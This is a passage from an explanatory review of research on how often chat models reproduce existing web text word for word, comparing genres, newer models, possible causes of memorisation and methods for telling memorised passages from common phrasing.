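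In encyclopedia articles, the long matches were passages of continuous prose. Claude 3 Opus reproduced eight full sentences in a row about black holes, covering topics such as the temperature of their radiation, the eighteenth-century scientists who first considered such objects, and the discoveries of the 1960s. Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced a passage listing the uses of water in farming, fishing, transport, heating, industry and sport. Any article on these subjects would include many of the same facts, but a writer working from the facts alone would choose and order them differently, and would be very unlikely to use the same wording for eight sentences.

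When asked for news articles, the models often quoted statements that real people had made to reporters or published online. Quotations should be word for word, so copying one exactly is not a fault if the article names the right speaker. For example, a GPT-4 Turbo article on Hurricane Harvey quoted a warning from the US National Weather Service and named the source correctly.

The attributions were unreliable, though. In an article about the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a sentence from the company's own announcement and presented it as a remark by Elon Musk. The same article attributed to Sam Altman a slightly reworded sentence from the announcement, about how hard it is to imagine the benefits and harms of human-level AI. In another reply to the same request, the model seemed to attribute that sentence to Greg Brockman. A user who published either article would spread a false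 quotation as well as copied text.

Aerni and colleagues show in full six replies that contain quotations. They judge the attribution correct in four, wrong in one and ambiguous in one. They picked these examples by hand, so the counts don't give an error rate. They also class as a quotation the longest match from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which explains gravitational waves and the collision of two black holes that produced them.

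Long matches were rarer in stories and reviews, and the short ones were often stock phrases. In the researchers' published random sample of 50-character matches, one from Claude 3 Haiku and one from GPT-4o-mini both begin "The sun was setting, casting". Two of the ten from Llama 3.1 405B contain "exploration of the human", followed by all or part of the word "condition". These fragments raise the overlap rate as much as 50 characters from a distinctive Wikipedia sentence would, so comparing genres by overlap rate alone understates how different their copied text is.

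### How far the 2024 rates can be stretched

Encyclopedia articles and tutorials had only 20 topics each, so a single topic can shift the average. If one encyclopedia topic had an overlap rate of 80 per cent and the other 19 averaged 24 per cent, the overall average would be about 27 per cent, and removing that one topic would lower it by about three points. The 27 per cent figure is therefore approximate, but the gap between encyclopedia articles and stories is too large for such a change to close.

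The known topics are also famous, and each has many web pages about it. The encyclopedia requests included evolution, dogs, water and black holes, and the news requests included the 2018 US midterm elections and Catalonia's declaration of independence. The 2024 test can't show whether a model asked about a little-known beetle or a village church would reproduce less because it has seen less, or would stay close to the one page it has seen.

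The choice of tutorial topics affected what kind of text the models reproduced. At least eight of the 20 topics involved software or machine learning, including web servers, computer vision and building a blog with WordPress. The finding that code dominates the longest matches in tutorials therefore applies to technical tutorials. With other topics, the longest matches in the whole study might also have been different.

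The researchers also did not test whether longer requests, with instructions on audience, length or structure, would give the same rates as their short templates. All the requests and the conversations taken from the chat logs were in English. A model has usually been trained on much less text in a less widely used language, and the 2024 results can't be used to estimate how often it would copy that text.

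### What is known about newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Several later studies compare newer models' writing with existing text, but they use different requests and measures and search much smaller sets of text. For instance, when Barmina and colleagues prompted open models with isolated sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 replies were complete copies of at least 50 tokens.

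The closest evidence for encyclopedia articles comes from *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write articles on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited subjects without looking anything up. They then compared each article with Wikipedia's own, mainly to find out whether a model can write accurately without staying close to Wikipedia's wording. The average overlap in three-word sequences was 0.026, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, scored 0.079 on the same subjects. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that its articles are partly rewritten from pages it retrieves.

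A long copied passage consists entirely of shared three-word sequences, so this measure gives an upper limit on verbatim copying. If 0.026 is a share of the sequences in the new article, copied passages made up at most 2.6 per cent of a typical article. If it is a share of the sequences in both articles together, the limit is nearer 8 per cent, because the Wikipedia articles were about twice as long. Both figures are far below 27 per cent. Large exceptions must also have been rare, because with a standard deviation of 0.017, fewer than ten of the 1,000 articles can have had an overlap above 0.2.

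This is encouraging, but several things could have kept the figure down. Unlike a plain request, this one included a list of section headings, which the model had drawn up in an earlier step, and told the model to put at least three to five links to other subjects in every sentence. A sentence with that many links will seldom match one on Wikipedia. The comparison also covered only one page per article, while the 2024 search covered 10 terabytes of web text. The wording of heavily edited articles also changes most, so a passage that GPT-5-mini had memorised from an older version might no longer have been on the page when Saeed and Razniewski made their comparison in early 2026.

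*StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of human and AI fiction, tested five newer models for copied text: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers took about 10,000 human-written stories, worked backwards to a prompt that could have led to each one, and gave those prompts to the models. They checked whether each new story shared a run of 13 words with the original, ignoring runs that also turned up when they paired stories at random. The share of stories with such a run ranged from 0.43 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

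Those are low rates for texts that averaged about 4,500 words, especially since each prompt was based on an existing story. A stricter check, which required several shared phrases and an unbroken copy of at least 30 tokens, flagged between 0.07 and 0.32 per cent of the stories. The strongest cases involved often-reprinted classics, such as Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *The Yellow Wallpaper* and Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*. The result agrees with the 2024 finding that requests for stories bring out little copying, but both checks compared each story only with its paired original, so they would have missed text copied from any other book or web page.

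The most recent figures, from October 2026, concern research papers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied why papers on natural language processing (NLP) now use the phrase "rather than" so often. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol write full-length papers from the titles and abstracts of 400 real ones. Half of the real papers were from 2019, so the models had probably seen them in training, and half were from 2026. As a safeguard, the researchers checked whether the models had copied from the rest of the original papers, which was not in the prompt.

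The models copied almost nothing. In first drafts based on the 2019 papers, 0.03 per cent of GPT-6-sol's 13-word sequences also appeared in the body of the original, excluding any that were in the abstract. That is about two sequences in a draft of nearly 6,000 words, which could come from a single shared run of 14 words. Three Claude models, tested on 100 of the papers, had rates between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent. The longest shared runs were mostly reference list entries and the titles of the original papers, along with one table of figures that many papers reprint. Results were much the same for the 2019 papers, which the models may have memorised, as for the 2026 papers.

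This does not prove that newer models have stopped copying. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared each draft with its own source paper and, as a check on chance matches, with one other paper. They did not search the web, so they would have missed any paragraph copied from a textbook, a software manual or a third paper on the same method. The cut-off of 13 words is also higher than the 2024 test's 50 characters, which is only eight or nine words of English.

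The task also matters within expository writing. Writing a research paper from its abstract gives a model much less reason to follow an existing text than writing an article or a tutorial does. The paper describes one particular experiment, and the model has to invent most of the details. An article about black holes covers facts that thousands of existing pages already explain, and a tutorial on a popular program may need the same commands as every other tutorial on it.

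GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its results show how much copying depends on the task. In 2024, it reproduced 605 characters of existing code when asked for a tutorial. In the research-paper check, 0.27 per cent of its 13-word sequences matched the 2019 originals, and Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute most of that to near-copies of the abstract it was given. The later study did not record which version of GPT-4o it used, so the versions may differ. Even so, the difference between these results means that a low score for GPT-6-sol on the research-paper check reveals little about how much it would copy when asked for a tutorial, the kind of request that led to most of the longest matches in 2024.

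## Why would encyclopedia articles and tutorials be more prone to it than stories?

Aerni and colleagues measured how much the genres differ, but their experiment could not show why. A model copies a passage from memory only if training has stored the passage and something in the request or the reply leads the model to it. Reference text and standard code may be stored more often because they appear more often in the training data. Requests for articles and tutorials may also lead to stored text more reliably than requests for stories do. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model continues a given text, so applying it to chat requests involves some inference.

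### Repetition across the web

Many websites republish Wikipedia articles, and programmers paste the same settings into tutorials, forum answers and their own projects. During training, each copy can further raise the probability of the same sequence of tokens. An amateur short story usually appears in only one or two places.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a great deal of repetition in the training data used at the time. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 61,000 times in C4, a collection of web pages. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4, and two more on versions with repeated text removed. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one training pass through the data, 1.9 per cent of the first model's tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied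 exactly from the training data, compared with less than 0.2 per cent for the other two.

The rate at which models reproduce a passage rises much faster than the number of copies in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often several models produced each 100-character sequence from their training data when they wrote without a prompt. Sequences that appeared ten times in the data came up about 1,000 times as often, on average, as those that appeared once. If this holds for larger models, they could reproduce reference text much more often than fiction even if people copy it only moderately more often.

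The same pattern appears when a tester supplies the beginning of a text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, chose sequences with between 2 and 900 copies in the Pile, the training data of the GPT-Neo models. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it produced those tokens exactly. The share of successes rose by about the same amount each time the number of copies doubled. With 150 tokens of context, a model with 2.7 billion weights completed 53.6 per cent of sequences with 100 copies.

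The texts compared in these studies also differed in other ways, and text that people copy often may be simpler. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by assigning the number of copies at random. They inserted passages from books, Wikipedia articles and other texts up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Memorisation still rose with the number of copies. With 100 billion tokens of training data, the larger model gave Wikipedia passages measurably higher probability after 4 copies, but a stricter test of memorisation showed a difference only from 16 copies. The same number of copies had less effect when the researchers trained the model on five times as much text, so a passage's share of the training data matters as well as the number of copies.

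Repetition is a good explanation for the Nginx configuration file, since copies of a standard file exist in many places. It also fits what Barmina and colleagues found in open models, whose long matches usually began with text that occurs many times in the training data. Developers now commonly remove duplicates before training, but this leaves near-copies behind. Carlini and colleagues found that removing duplicates reduced memorisation of sequences with up to about 100 copies in the original data, but not of those with more.

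Encyclopedia articles are a less clear case. Wikipedia contains little repetition. Lee and colleagues classed only 0.39 per cent of its English pages as near-duplicates, and most of those they saw were automatically generated, such as pages of sports results. The figure for a large collection of news articles was 13.6 per cent, because many sites carry the same reports. If repetition alone determined the ranking, we might expect news to produce at least as much copied text as encyclopedia articles, but in 2024 it produced less. The comparison is loose, though, because it leaves out copies of Wikipedia on other sites.

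Publishers and websites have reprinted classic stories many times, so a model has probably memorised parts of them. But asking for a new story rarely makes the model reproduce those parts. Repetition can explain why a model memorised a passage, but not why some requests make the model reproduce it and others don't.

The effect of repetition also depends on how a developer trains the model. Developers trained the open Apertus models with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the models' word-for-word recall of book passages inserted into the training data stayed at baseline however often the passages appeared.

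### Extra training on chosen sources

A developer can also repeat a source deliberately, by choosing what share of the training data it makes up. If a small collection gets a large share, the model trains on it several times, while it may see only part of a much larger one. A developer who considers Wikipedia unusually reliable has a reason to give it extra weight, which would have much the same effect as adding copies of every article.

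The companies behind the models in the 2024 test do not disclose their training mixtures, so this remains a conjecture for those models. Open models show how large the effect on exposure can be. Comma, one of the models that Barmina and colleagues tested, was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a collection of only about 464 billion, so it must have been trained on each document just over four times on average.

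A second model, DFM Decoder, shows how unevenly a training mixture can draw on its sources. Its developers trained Comma on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from Dynaword, a Danish collection of about 7 billion tokens, and the rest from Comma's original collection. The model therefore saw a typical Danish document two or three more times, while the additional training could cover only about 2 per cent of the original collection. Near-verbatim recall of Dynaword text rose only slightly during this training, from 0.038 to 0.046.

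Earlier studies disagree about how much an extra pass over the training data matters. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes made a model produce training sequences about three times as often, whether the sequences had few or many copies. Lee and colleagues found that a second pass raised the share of copied tokens from 0.19 to 0.26 per cent in one of the two models trained on cleaned data, and from 0.14 to 0.17 per cent in the other. In the model trained on the original data, the share fell from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent.

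When a model sees a text during training may also matter. Wei and colleagues found that if they inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. If they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than if they spread the same passages over the whole of training. A developer who saves reference text for the final stage might therefore make the model copy more of it without showing it more often. The Apertus developers saw signs that their model remembered passages from earlier in training better, but their unusual training method may be the reason.

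Extra weight on Wikipedia in training would not explain the code in tutorials unless developers favoured programming sites as well. It would also repeat every Wikipedia article equally, including those on minor beetles and black holes, whereas other websites are much more likely to have copied the one on black holes.

### Few acceptable wordings

Some of the text in tutorials and encyclopedia articles has to be exact. A command with one wrong character may not work, and an article on black holes has to give the same names and dates as every other article on them. This leaves the model few choices, so the most probable next token will often be the one in an existing text, even if the model is not recalling that particular text.

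The chance of matching a passage without having seen it falls quickly as the writer gains freedom. If a 50-token passage is fixed except for two places where a writer could choose between two equally good words, a model that knows the rules and facts but has never seen the passage would match it one time in four. With ten such places, the chance is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in 1,000. Import lines at the top of a program may have only one or two free choices, while a paragraph of prose normally has far more than ten.

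Experiments confirm that models can complete some text without having memorised it. Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-Neo and to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Predictability therefore accounted for a small part of the exact completions, and the predictable text did not resemble an encyclopedia paragraph.

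*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a more direct test. The researchers took 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model to see whether it would still complete them. They were repeating an earlier experiment, in which models had sometimes completed a text word for word without having seen it in that form. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, adds that many apparent cases of memorising a text after one exposure are reconstructions of templates. A licence or a configuration file with slightly different settings could well be such a case.

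Frequent text also tends to be predictable, which makes this explanation harder to separate from repetition. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models on artificial languages with known grammars. A model could more easily predict strings that the grammar often generated, even if it had never seen them, because they shared more of their patterns with other strings. For a similar reason, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) excludes code from its sample of memorised text, after finding that the code often contained boilerplate.

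This explanation works best for short pieces of code and for sentences full of names and dates. It cannot explain more distinctive matches, such as the eight sentences about black holes or the page styling that GPT-4 Turbo reproduced.

### The request as an address

A request for an encyclopedia article about water specifies both a kind of text and a subject, and one very well-known page fits both. A story request rarely points to a single text in this way. For example, one of the Reddit prompts in the 2024 test was for a story about a bartender who can see other people's stress levels. The model may have been trained on thousands of stories set in bars, but none of them is the standard story on that premise.

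The request may therefore make the opening of a familiar page more probable. Once the model has written part of that opening, those words can lead it to reproduce more of the memorised passage. They could work in the same way as the prefix that a tester supplies in an extraction test.

Longer prefixes bring out more memorised text. In the test by Carlini and colleagues, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 33 per cent of the sequences when it had 50 tokens of context, and 65 per cent when it had 450. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (October 2026), Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues examined what happens when other text comes before the prefix. They gave three chat models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each of about 50,000 passages of web text. They counted a passage as extractable if the model's probability of continuing with exactly the next 32 tokens was above roughly one in nine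 million.

For Llama 3 8B, the number of extractable passages rose from 116 with the shortest prefix to 384 with the middle one and 659 with the longest. The researchers repeated the test with a document on a related subject placed before the prefix. Of the passages that were extractable with the document, without it, or both, 72 per cent were extractable both ways at 32 tokens and 91 per cent at 128 tokens. The further a model is into a memorised passage, the less the text before that passage seems to matter.

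When the prefix is short, the text before it can greatly change the probability of the memorised continuation. In one example, the prefix was the beginning of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", and the text before it included a question about what to call someone who loves silence. Adding that text made the next lines of the poem about 250,000 times more probable. This case was unusual, however. Satvaty and colleagues found that additional text more often pushed a passage below the threshold than above it. With short prefixes, a related document tended to lower the probabilities more than an unrelated one did, so sharing a subject with a memorised passage is evidently not enough to make a model reproduce it.

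A longer prefix helps a model continue a memorised passage only if the prefix matches that passage. This is consistent with GitHub's study of Copilot, which found that Copilot recited mostly when it had little context. A long file of original code makes standard text a less likely continuation, whereas an almost empty file could still begin in the most common ways. Similarly, when a request for an encyclopedia article gives little detail, the best-known article may be the most probable reply.

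Applying the prefix results to chat requests is still an inference, because neither Carlini and colleagues nor Satvaty and colleagues measured how often an ordinary request leads a model to write the opening of an existing page. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix inside the user's message, so that the model had to continue the passage in a new reply, measured memorisation fell greatly for all three models. The break between request and reply therefore hinders reproduction, but not once a model has begun to reproduce a page within its own reply.

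Barmina and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they prompted base models with a sentence from an academic text, the output often continued into a standard open-access licence notice. A cue about the kind of document was apparently enough to produce text that such documents share. They leave testing prompts that name a document's subject or title to future research. Such prompts would be much closer to a request for an encyclopedia article.

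The black hole passage also suggests that a model can start copying word for word without having reproduced the opening exactly. The match in Claude 3 Opus's reply starts with the full stop at the end of a sentence, so the words just before it must have differed from the text in the snapshot. The model may have followed the page loosely before copying it word for word.

### Post-training on model answers

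During post-training, developers show a model examples of good replies or reward it for replies that people prefer. If many of those replies resemble reference articles and how-to pages, the model may learn to answer factual requests in the style of Wikipedia or a programming site, which could bring its wording closer to pages it has memorised. Post-training data might also contain passages copied from such pages, which would lead the model to repeat more of their text.

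There is little evidence for or against this, because the post-training data for the models in the main 2024 test is not public either. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, partly because post-training data would need its own index, and they note that post-training could make a model more or less likely to reproduce text.

Post-training is unlikely to fully explain the black hole article. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-mini reproduced some of the same lines, although the two companies post-train their models separately. A simpler explanation for the shared wording is that both companies used the same page in pretraining. Post-training might still have made both models more likely to use that wording.

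Researchers could test this with the fully open OLMo models. They could give the base model an encyclopedia-style title and heading, ask the chat version for an article on the same subject, and compare the text each one copies. The comparison would be imperfect because the two prompts could not be identical. Searching the post-training data would at least show whether the copied passages occur there too.

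### Genre or fame?

The prompts that led to the longest prose matches in 2024 asked for reference or news writing, but they also named famous subjects: black holes, water and the first observation of gravitational waves. Most of the story prompts, by contrast, were premises that Reddit users had posted only that year. Genre and subject changed together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed to the difference.

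A comparison of news articles comes closer to separating the effect of genre from that of what a model has read about a subject. When Aerni and colleagues requested articles about events that the models could have read about in training, the overlap rate was almost twice as high as for later events. The genre was the same, which suggests that what a model has read about a subject makes a large difference. But the example prompts for later events specify a "(fictional) news article", while those for earlier events omit "fictional". That word may have encouraged more inventive writing and so accounted for part of the gap.

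A subject's fame alone does not seem to be enough to make a model reproduce text about it. The film review prompts named some of the best-known films ever made, yet argumentative writing had a lower overlap rate than expository writing for every model. This fits the address explanation, since a famous film has thousands of reviews and no standard one. Wei and colleagues also compared passages from popular and unpopular books that they inserted equally often. The smaller model memorised both kinds about equally well, and the larger one did only slightly better on the popular books. If the same is true of web pages, fame matters mainly because it leads people to make more copies.

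A better test would vary genre and subject independently. Researchers would ask a model for an encyclopedia article and a story about black holes, then for an article and a story about an obscure subject, such as a beetle with only one short page on the web. The table shows roughly what they should find if each explanation were the main cause.

| Main cause | Article on black holes | Article on the beetle | Story about black holes | Story about the beetle |
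|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition across the web | Much copying | Little | Some, where the story explains the science | Little |
| Extra training on reference sources | Much | Much | Some, where the story explains the science | Some, where it describes the beetle |
| Few acceptable wordings | Many short matches | Many short matches | Few | Few |
| The request as an address | Much, mostly from one page | Much, if the model has memorised the page | Little | Little |
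| Post-training | Much, in the chat version only | Much, in the chat version only | Little | Little |

The causes probably work together. Most likely, the model memorises a passage because it was repeated in the training data, and the request then prompts the model to reproduce it. In that case the article on black holes would contain far more copied text than any of the other three replies. Researchers could also request a story in which an astronomer explains black holes to a child, which would cover the same facts without asking for a reference article. They could also ask for "a 1,000-word overview" instead of "an encyclopedia article". If the wording of the request helps trigger the copying, this change should reduce it, because "overview" is less closely associated with Wikipedia.

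The researchers would need dozens of famous and obscure subjects rather than one pair, replies of similar length, and a model whose training data is public, so that they could count the copies of each page in it. They would also need some subjects that first appeared after the training data ended, to measure how many matches occur when the model cannot have been trained on the page. Any matches above that level would suggest memorisation.

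Wei and colleagues built models that would allow an even more direct test of repetition. They chose Wikipedia passages about events too recent for the original training data and added each one to that data a random number of times. Other researchers could train one of these models to answer requests, then ask it for an article and a story about each event. If the articles copied more from passages that had been added more often, but the stories copied little from any of them, repetition would explain which passages the model had memorised, and the kind of text requested would explain when it reproduced them.

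## Does a match show memory, or only common phrasing?

The eight sentences about black holes that Claude 3 Opus shared with Wikipedia cannot be a coincidence, but copies that long make up little of the overlap rates. Only about 2.5 per cent of the replies in the 2024 test contained a match of at least 100 characters, so most of the matching text must have come in pieces of 50 to 99 characters, or roughly 8 to 17 words. A piece of that length may be text the model has memorised or a phrase that anyone might write. If most are common phrases, the overlap rate mainly measures how conventional a model's prose is.

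Aerni and colleagues published a random sample of matches from each model, each 50 characters long. One from GPT-4o, "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", appears on only a handful of web pages. One from GPT-4 Turbo, "As days turned into months, and months into years," could open a chapter in many novels. Many others are harder to classify. Llama 3.1 70B wrote "Robert De Niro, James Woods, and Elizabeth McGove", which lists the stars of one film. GPT-4o wrote "built as a temporary exhibit for the 1889 World's", a fact about the Eiffel Tower that can be worded in only a few ways.

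Aerni and colleagues call the line between common language and problematic copying "fuzzy and subjective". The threshold of 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters, used in extraction studies would have excluded most stock phrases, but it would also have missed real copies. In their example of a tyre-changing tutorial, two consecutive sentences about the jack match a web page for a total of about 140 characters, which is below that threshold. Each sentence is ordinary, but two people would be unlikely to write both in exactly the same words.

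### How predictable the matching strings are

If the matches are mostly stock phrases, a language model should find them easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, each based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is

$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

A perplexity of 300 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 300 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower values mean more predictable text.

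Aerni and colleagues picked 50-character strings at random from the matching and non-matching parts of the chat models' replies, taking at most one string of each kind from any reply. They then measured the strings' perplexity with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and did the same for text written by people.

| Source of the strings | Median perplexity, matching | Median perplexity, not matching |
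|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 281.9 | 369.6 |
| People | 277.8 | 414.5 |

The matching strings are more predictable, which supports the objection up to a point. The difference in perplexity compounds with each token, so a 12-token string with a perplexity of 281.9 is about 26 times as probable as one with a perplexity of 369.6. The matching strings from models and from people also have almost the same median perplexity, so by this measure a typical match in a chat model's reply is no more distinctive than one in human writing.

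However, perplexity is a poor way to judge individual strings. Pythia also learned from web text, so it may predict a much-copied passage as easily as a stock phrase. The human-written strings with the lowest perplexity include web addresses and the printers' filler text "Lorem ipsum", which people copy rather than compose. One of the chat models' highest-perplexity strings is "involves overcoming significant technical challeng", a bland phrase whose cut-off last word probably raised its perplexity.

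*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a score that comes closer to separating memory from predictability. The score is the probability the model assigns to a passage's ending given its opening, $P(s \mid p)$, divided by the ending's probability without the opening, $P(s)$. Common wording is fairly probable in any context, so the opening should make little difference. If the model has memorised the ending as part of one particular passage, the opening should make it far more probable.

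In tests with the OPT and Llama models, passages with low scores read like natural English. One, in which a ship's purser gives a woman a form to fill in, scored 1.48. Passages with high scores had web addresses, heavy formatting or niche subjects, or were boilerplate such as companies' terms and conditions. A high score can therefore indicate memorisation, but it doesn't show that the text is anybody's distinctive writing. Outside testers usually can't calculate the score for a commercial chat model, because they would need the model's probabilities for text they choose.

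In their study of open models, Barmina and colleagues tried to rule out explanations other than memorisation one at a time. They first kept only outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens, which removed short coincidences. Next they left out code and boilerplate. Finally, they kept only matches whose first 50 tokens occurred fewer than ten times in the training data. That last step is strict, because models memorise duplicated text most readily, and it would probably discard copies such as the Nginx configuration file.

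### What people write when they do the same tasks

People who write stories or reviews also use stock phrases, so their writing gives some idea of how many matches to expect without copying. Aerni and colleagues collected 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations that Reddit users posted in answer to the prompts the models received, and 4,388 IMDb reviews of the same films. They used only texts posted after the models' training cut-offs. These were also too recent to be in the web snapshot, so the search couldn't match a text to itself.

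The median overlap rate was zero for all three kinds of human writing (stories, explanations and reviews), so at least half of the texts of each kind contained no matching string of 50 characters. Most of the models' medians were above zero, and the highest was 7.5 per cent. The models' averages for stories and explanations were also higher than people's.

Film reviews were an exception. Those written by people had an average overlap rate of more than 7 per cent, although the median was zero. To find out why, the researchers looked up the source of the longest match in each of the 135 reviews with an overlap rate of at least 80 per cent. The text came from older IMDb reviews in 101 cases and from reviews on other websites in another 21. The researchers attribute the high average to this plagiarism.

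If every review counts equally, plagiarism on that scale can explain only part of the average. The 135 reviews are 3.1 per cent of the total, so they can add at most 3.1 percentage points. The remaining four points or so must come from reviews with less overlap, whose sources the researchers did not trace. Some of those reviewers may have copied a paragraph or two, and others may have used the stock phrases of film criticism.

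People can paste in text from the web while they write, which the models in this test could not do. Aerni and colleagues therefore consider the gap between models and people a lower bound. They expect that people without internet access would have matched the web even less.

Differences in style could have the opposite effect. Reddit users make spelling mistakes, use slang and write about their own lives, and an exact search misses a stock phrase containing a typo. Chat models write polished standard English that resembles edited web pages. Some of the gap could exist even if the models had memorised only common phrases. Correcting the spelling and punctuation of the human texts before searching would show how much of the gap comes from such errors.

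Nobody has measured the human overlap rate for encyclopedia articles or tutorials, and requests for these led to most of the longest copies. Such texts leave any writer fewer choices of wording, so the human rate may be well above zero. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 27 per cent for encyclopedia articles is unusual.

### Comparison with professional writers

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) compared language models with more accomplished writers. They took excerpts from books, popular modern poems and famous speeches, then gave the models an opening sentence from each kind of text and had them write several paragraphs. They searched for the wording of the human and model texts in RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. For the human texts, they excluded any document that copied or quoted them, since a famous speech would otherwise match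 copies of itself.

Lu and colleagues set a minimum length of $L$ words and calculate the share of a text's words that are not part of any sequence of at least $L$ words found in the collection. They add up these shares over a range of minimum lengths to get the Creativity Index. A writer who uses more word combinations that nobody has put on the web scores higher.

On average, the human texts scored 66.2 per cent higher on the index than the models' texts, with differences of 52.2 per cent for novels, 31.1 per cent for poems and 115.3 per cent for speeches. But the index also covers sequences much shorter than 50 characters. At a minimum length of 11 words, or about 60 characters, the share of unmatched words was only 3.7 percentage points higher in the novel excerpts than in the text from an OLMo chat model. The professional novelists' advantage was therefore quite small at the lengths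 that matter for the overlap rate.

Lu and colleagues also found that training on human preferences made models less original. Three models scored 30.1 per cent lower than their base versions, but only 8.9 per cent lower when close paraphrases also counted as matches. The researchers suspect that the models had settled on wording that people like. If so, some of the matching text in chat replies comes from a common style rather than particular passages.

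Another result from Lu and colleagues is more suggestive of copying. They counted how many documents they needed to match half the words in a text, this time including paraphrases. On average, they needed 13.4 documents for a model's text and 41.2 for a human one. The models may have drawn heavily on a few documents, or conventional prose may tend to resemble other conventional prose. Lu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that a model memorised a specific document.

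Scores varied widely among the human writers. Classic novels scored 21.6 per cent higher than young adult fiction, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4 per cent higher than *Twilight*. A model can therefore look more or less original depending on which writers a tester compares it with.

### News from before and after the cut-off

The news requests in the 2024 test make it possible to compare a model with itself, which avoids the problem of choosing suitable people to compare it with. The model writes about events before and after its training cut-off in the same genre and much the same style, but it cannot have memorised reports of the later events.

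The overlap rate was almost twice as high for earlier events as for later ones. If the rate for later events is what to expect from a model with no memory of the event, common phrasing accounts for slightly more than half of the rate for earlier events. Some of that share may also be memorised, because a model can reuse sentences from older articles when it writes about a new event.

The two sets of articles did not have an equal chance of matching, though. The prompts for later events included the word "fictional", and the snapshot ended in March 2022, so it contained no reports of those events. One sampled match from Gemini 1.5 Flash, in an article about Hurricane Harvey, is ", which made landfall near Rockport on Friday, Aug". A person who knew only the facts might also have written that string, and it could match reports of Harvey in the snapshot. An equally standard sentence about a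 storm in 2024 would have had no reports to match. A newer snapshot that covered both sets of events would make the comparison fairer.

### A matched comparison with known training data

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) developed this kind of test much further. In a matched comparison, researchers apply the same procedure to text from a model's training data and to similar text the model cannot have seen. If the model reproduces both equally often, its success with the training data is no evidence of memory.

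A deliberately silly test shows that a chat model can reproduce training text without recalling it from memory. A chat version of OLMo 2 was given Wikipedia passages and told to repeat them word for word. It exactly repeated 70.1 per cent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of 3,000 passages from after its training cut-off, in both cases just by copying the prompt.

Cooper and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 32-billion-weight base version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cut-off in December 2023, and another 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it would continue with the exact ending, either 10 or 50 tokens long.

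To decide whether one passage counts as memorised, they compare its score with the scores of the later passages, which serve as controls. The score can be the probability that the model gives to the correct ending. For a passage $s$ and controls $W_1, \dots, W_N$, they calculate

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \left|\{\,i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\,\}\right|}{N + 1}$$

This is called a conformal p-value. The numerator is the number of controls that score at least as high as the passage, plus one for the passage itself. If four of the 5,000 controls do, the p-value is 5/5,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

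The calculation requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. A passage that the model has never seen, and that is otherwise like the controls, is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top five is 5/5,001. A tester who counts a passage as memorised only if its p-value is at most 0.1 per cent will therefore be wrong about an unseen passage no more than about once in 1,000 times.

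In the simplest version, the model always outputs its most probable next token, and a passage scores 1 if the whole ending is correct and 0 otherwise. The false-positive rate then depends on how many controls the model completes correctly.

| Length of ending | Completed, from training data | False-positive rate from later passages | False-positive rate as a share of completions |
|---|---|---|---|
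| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

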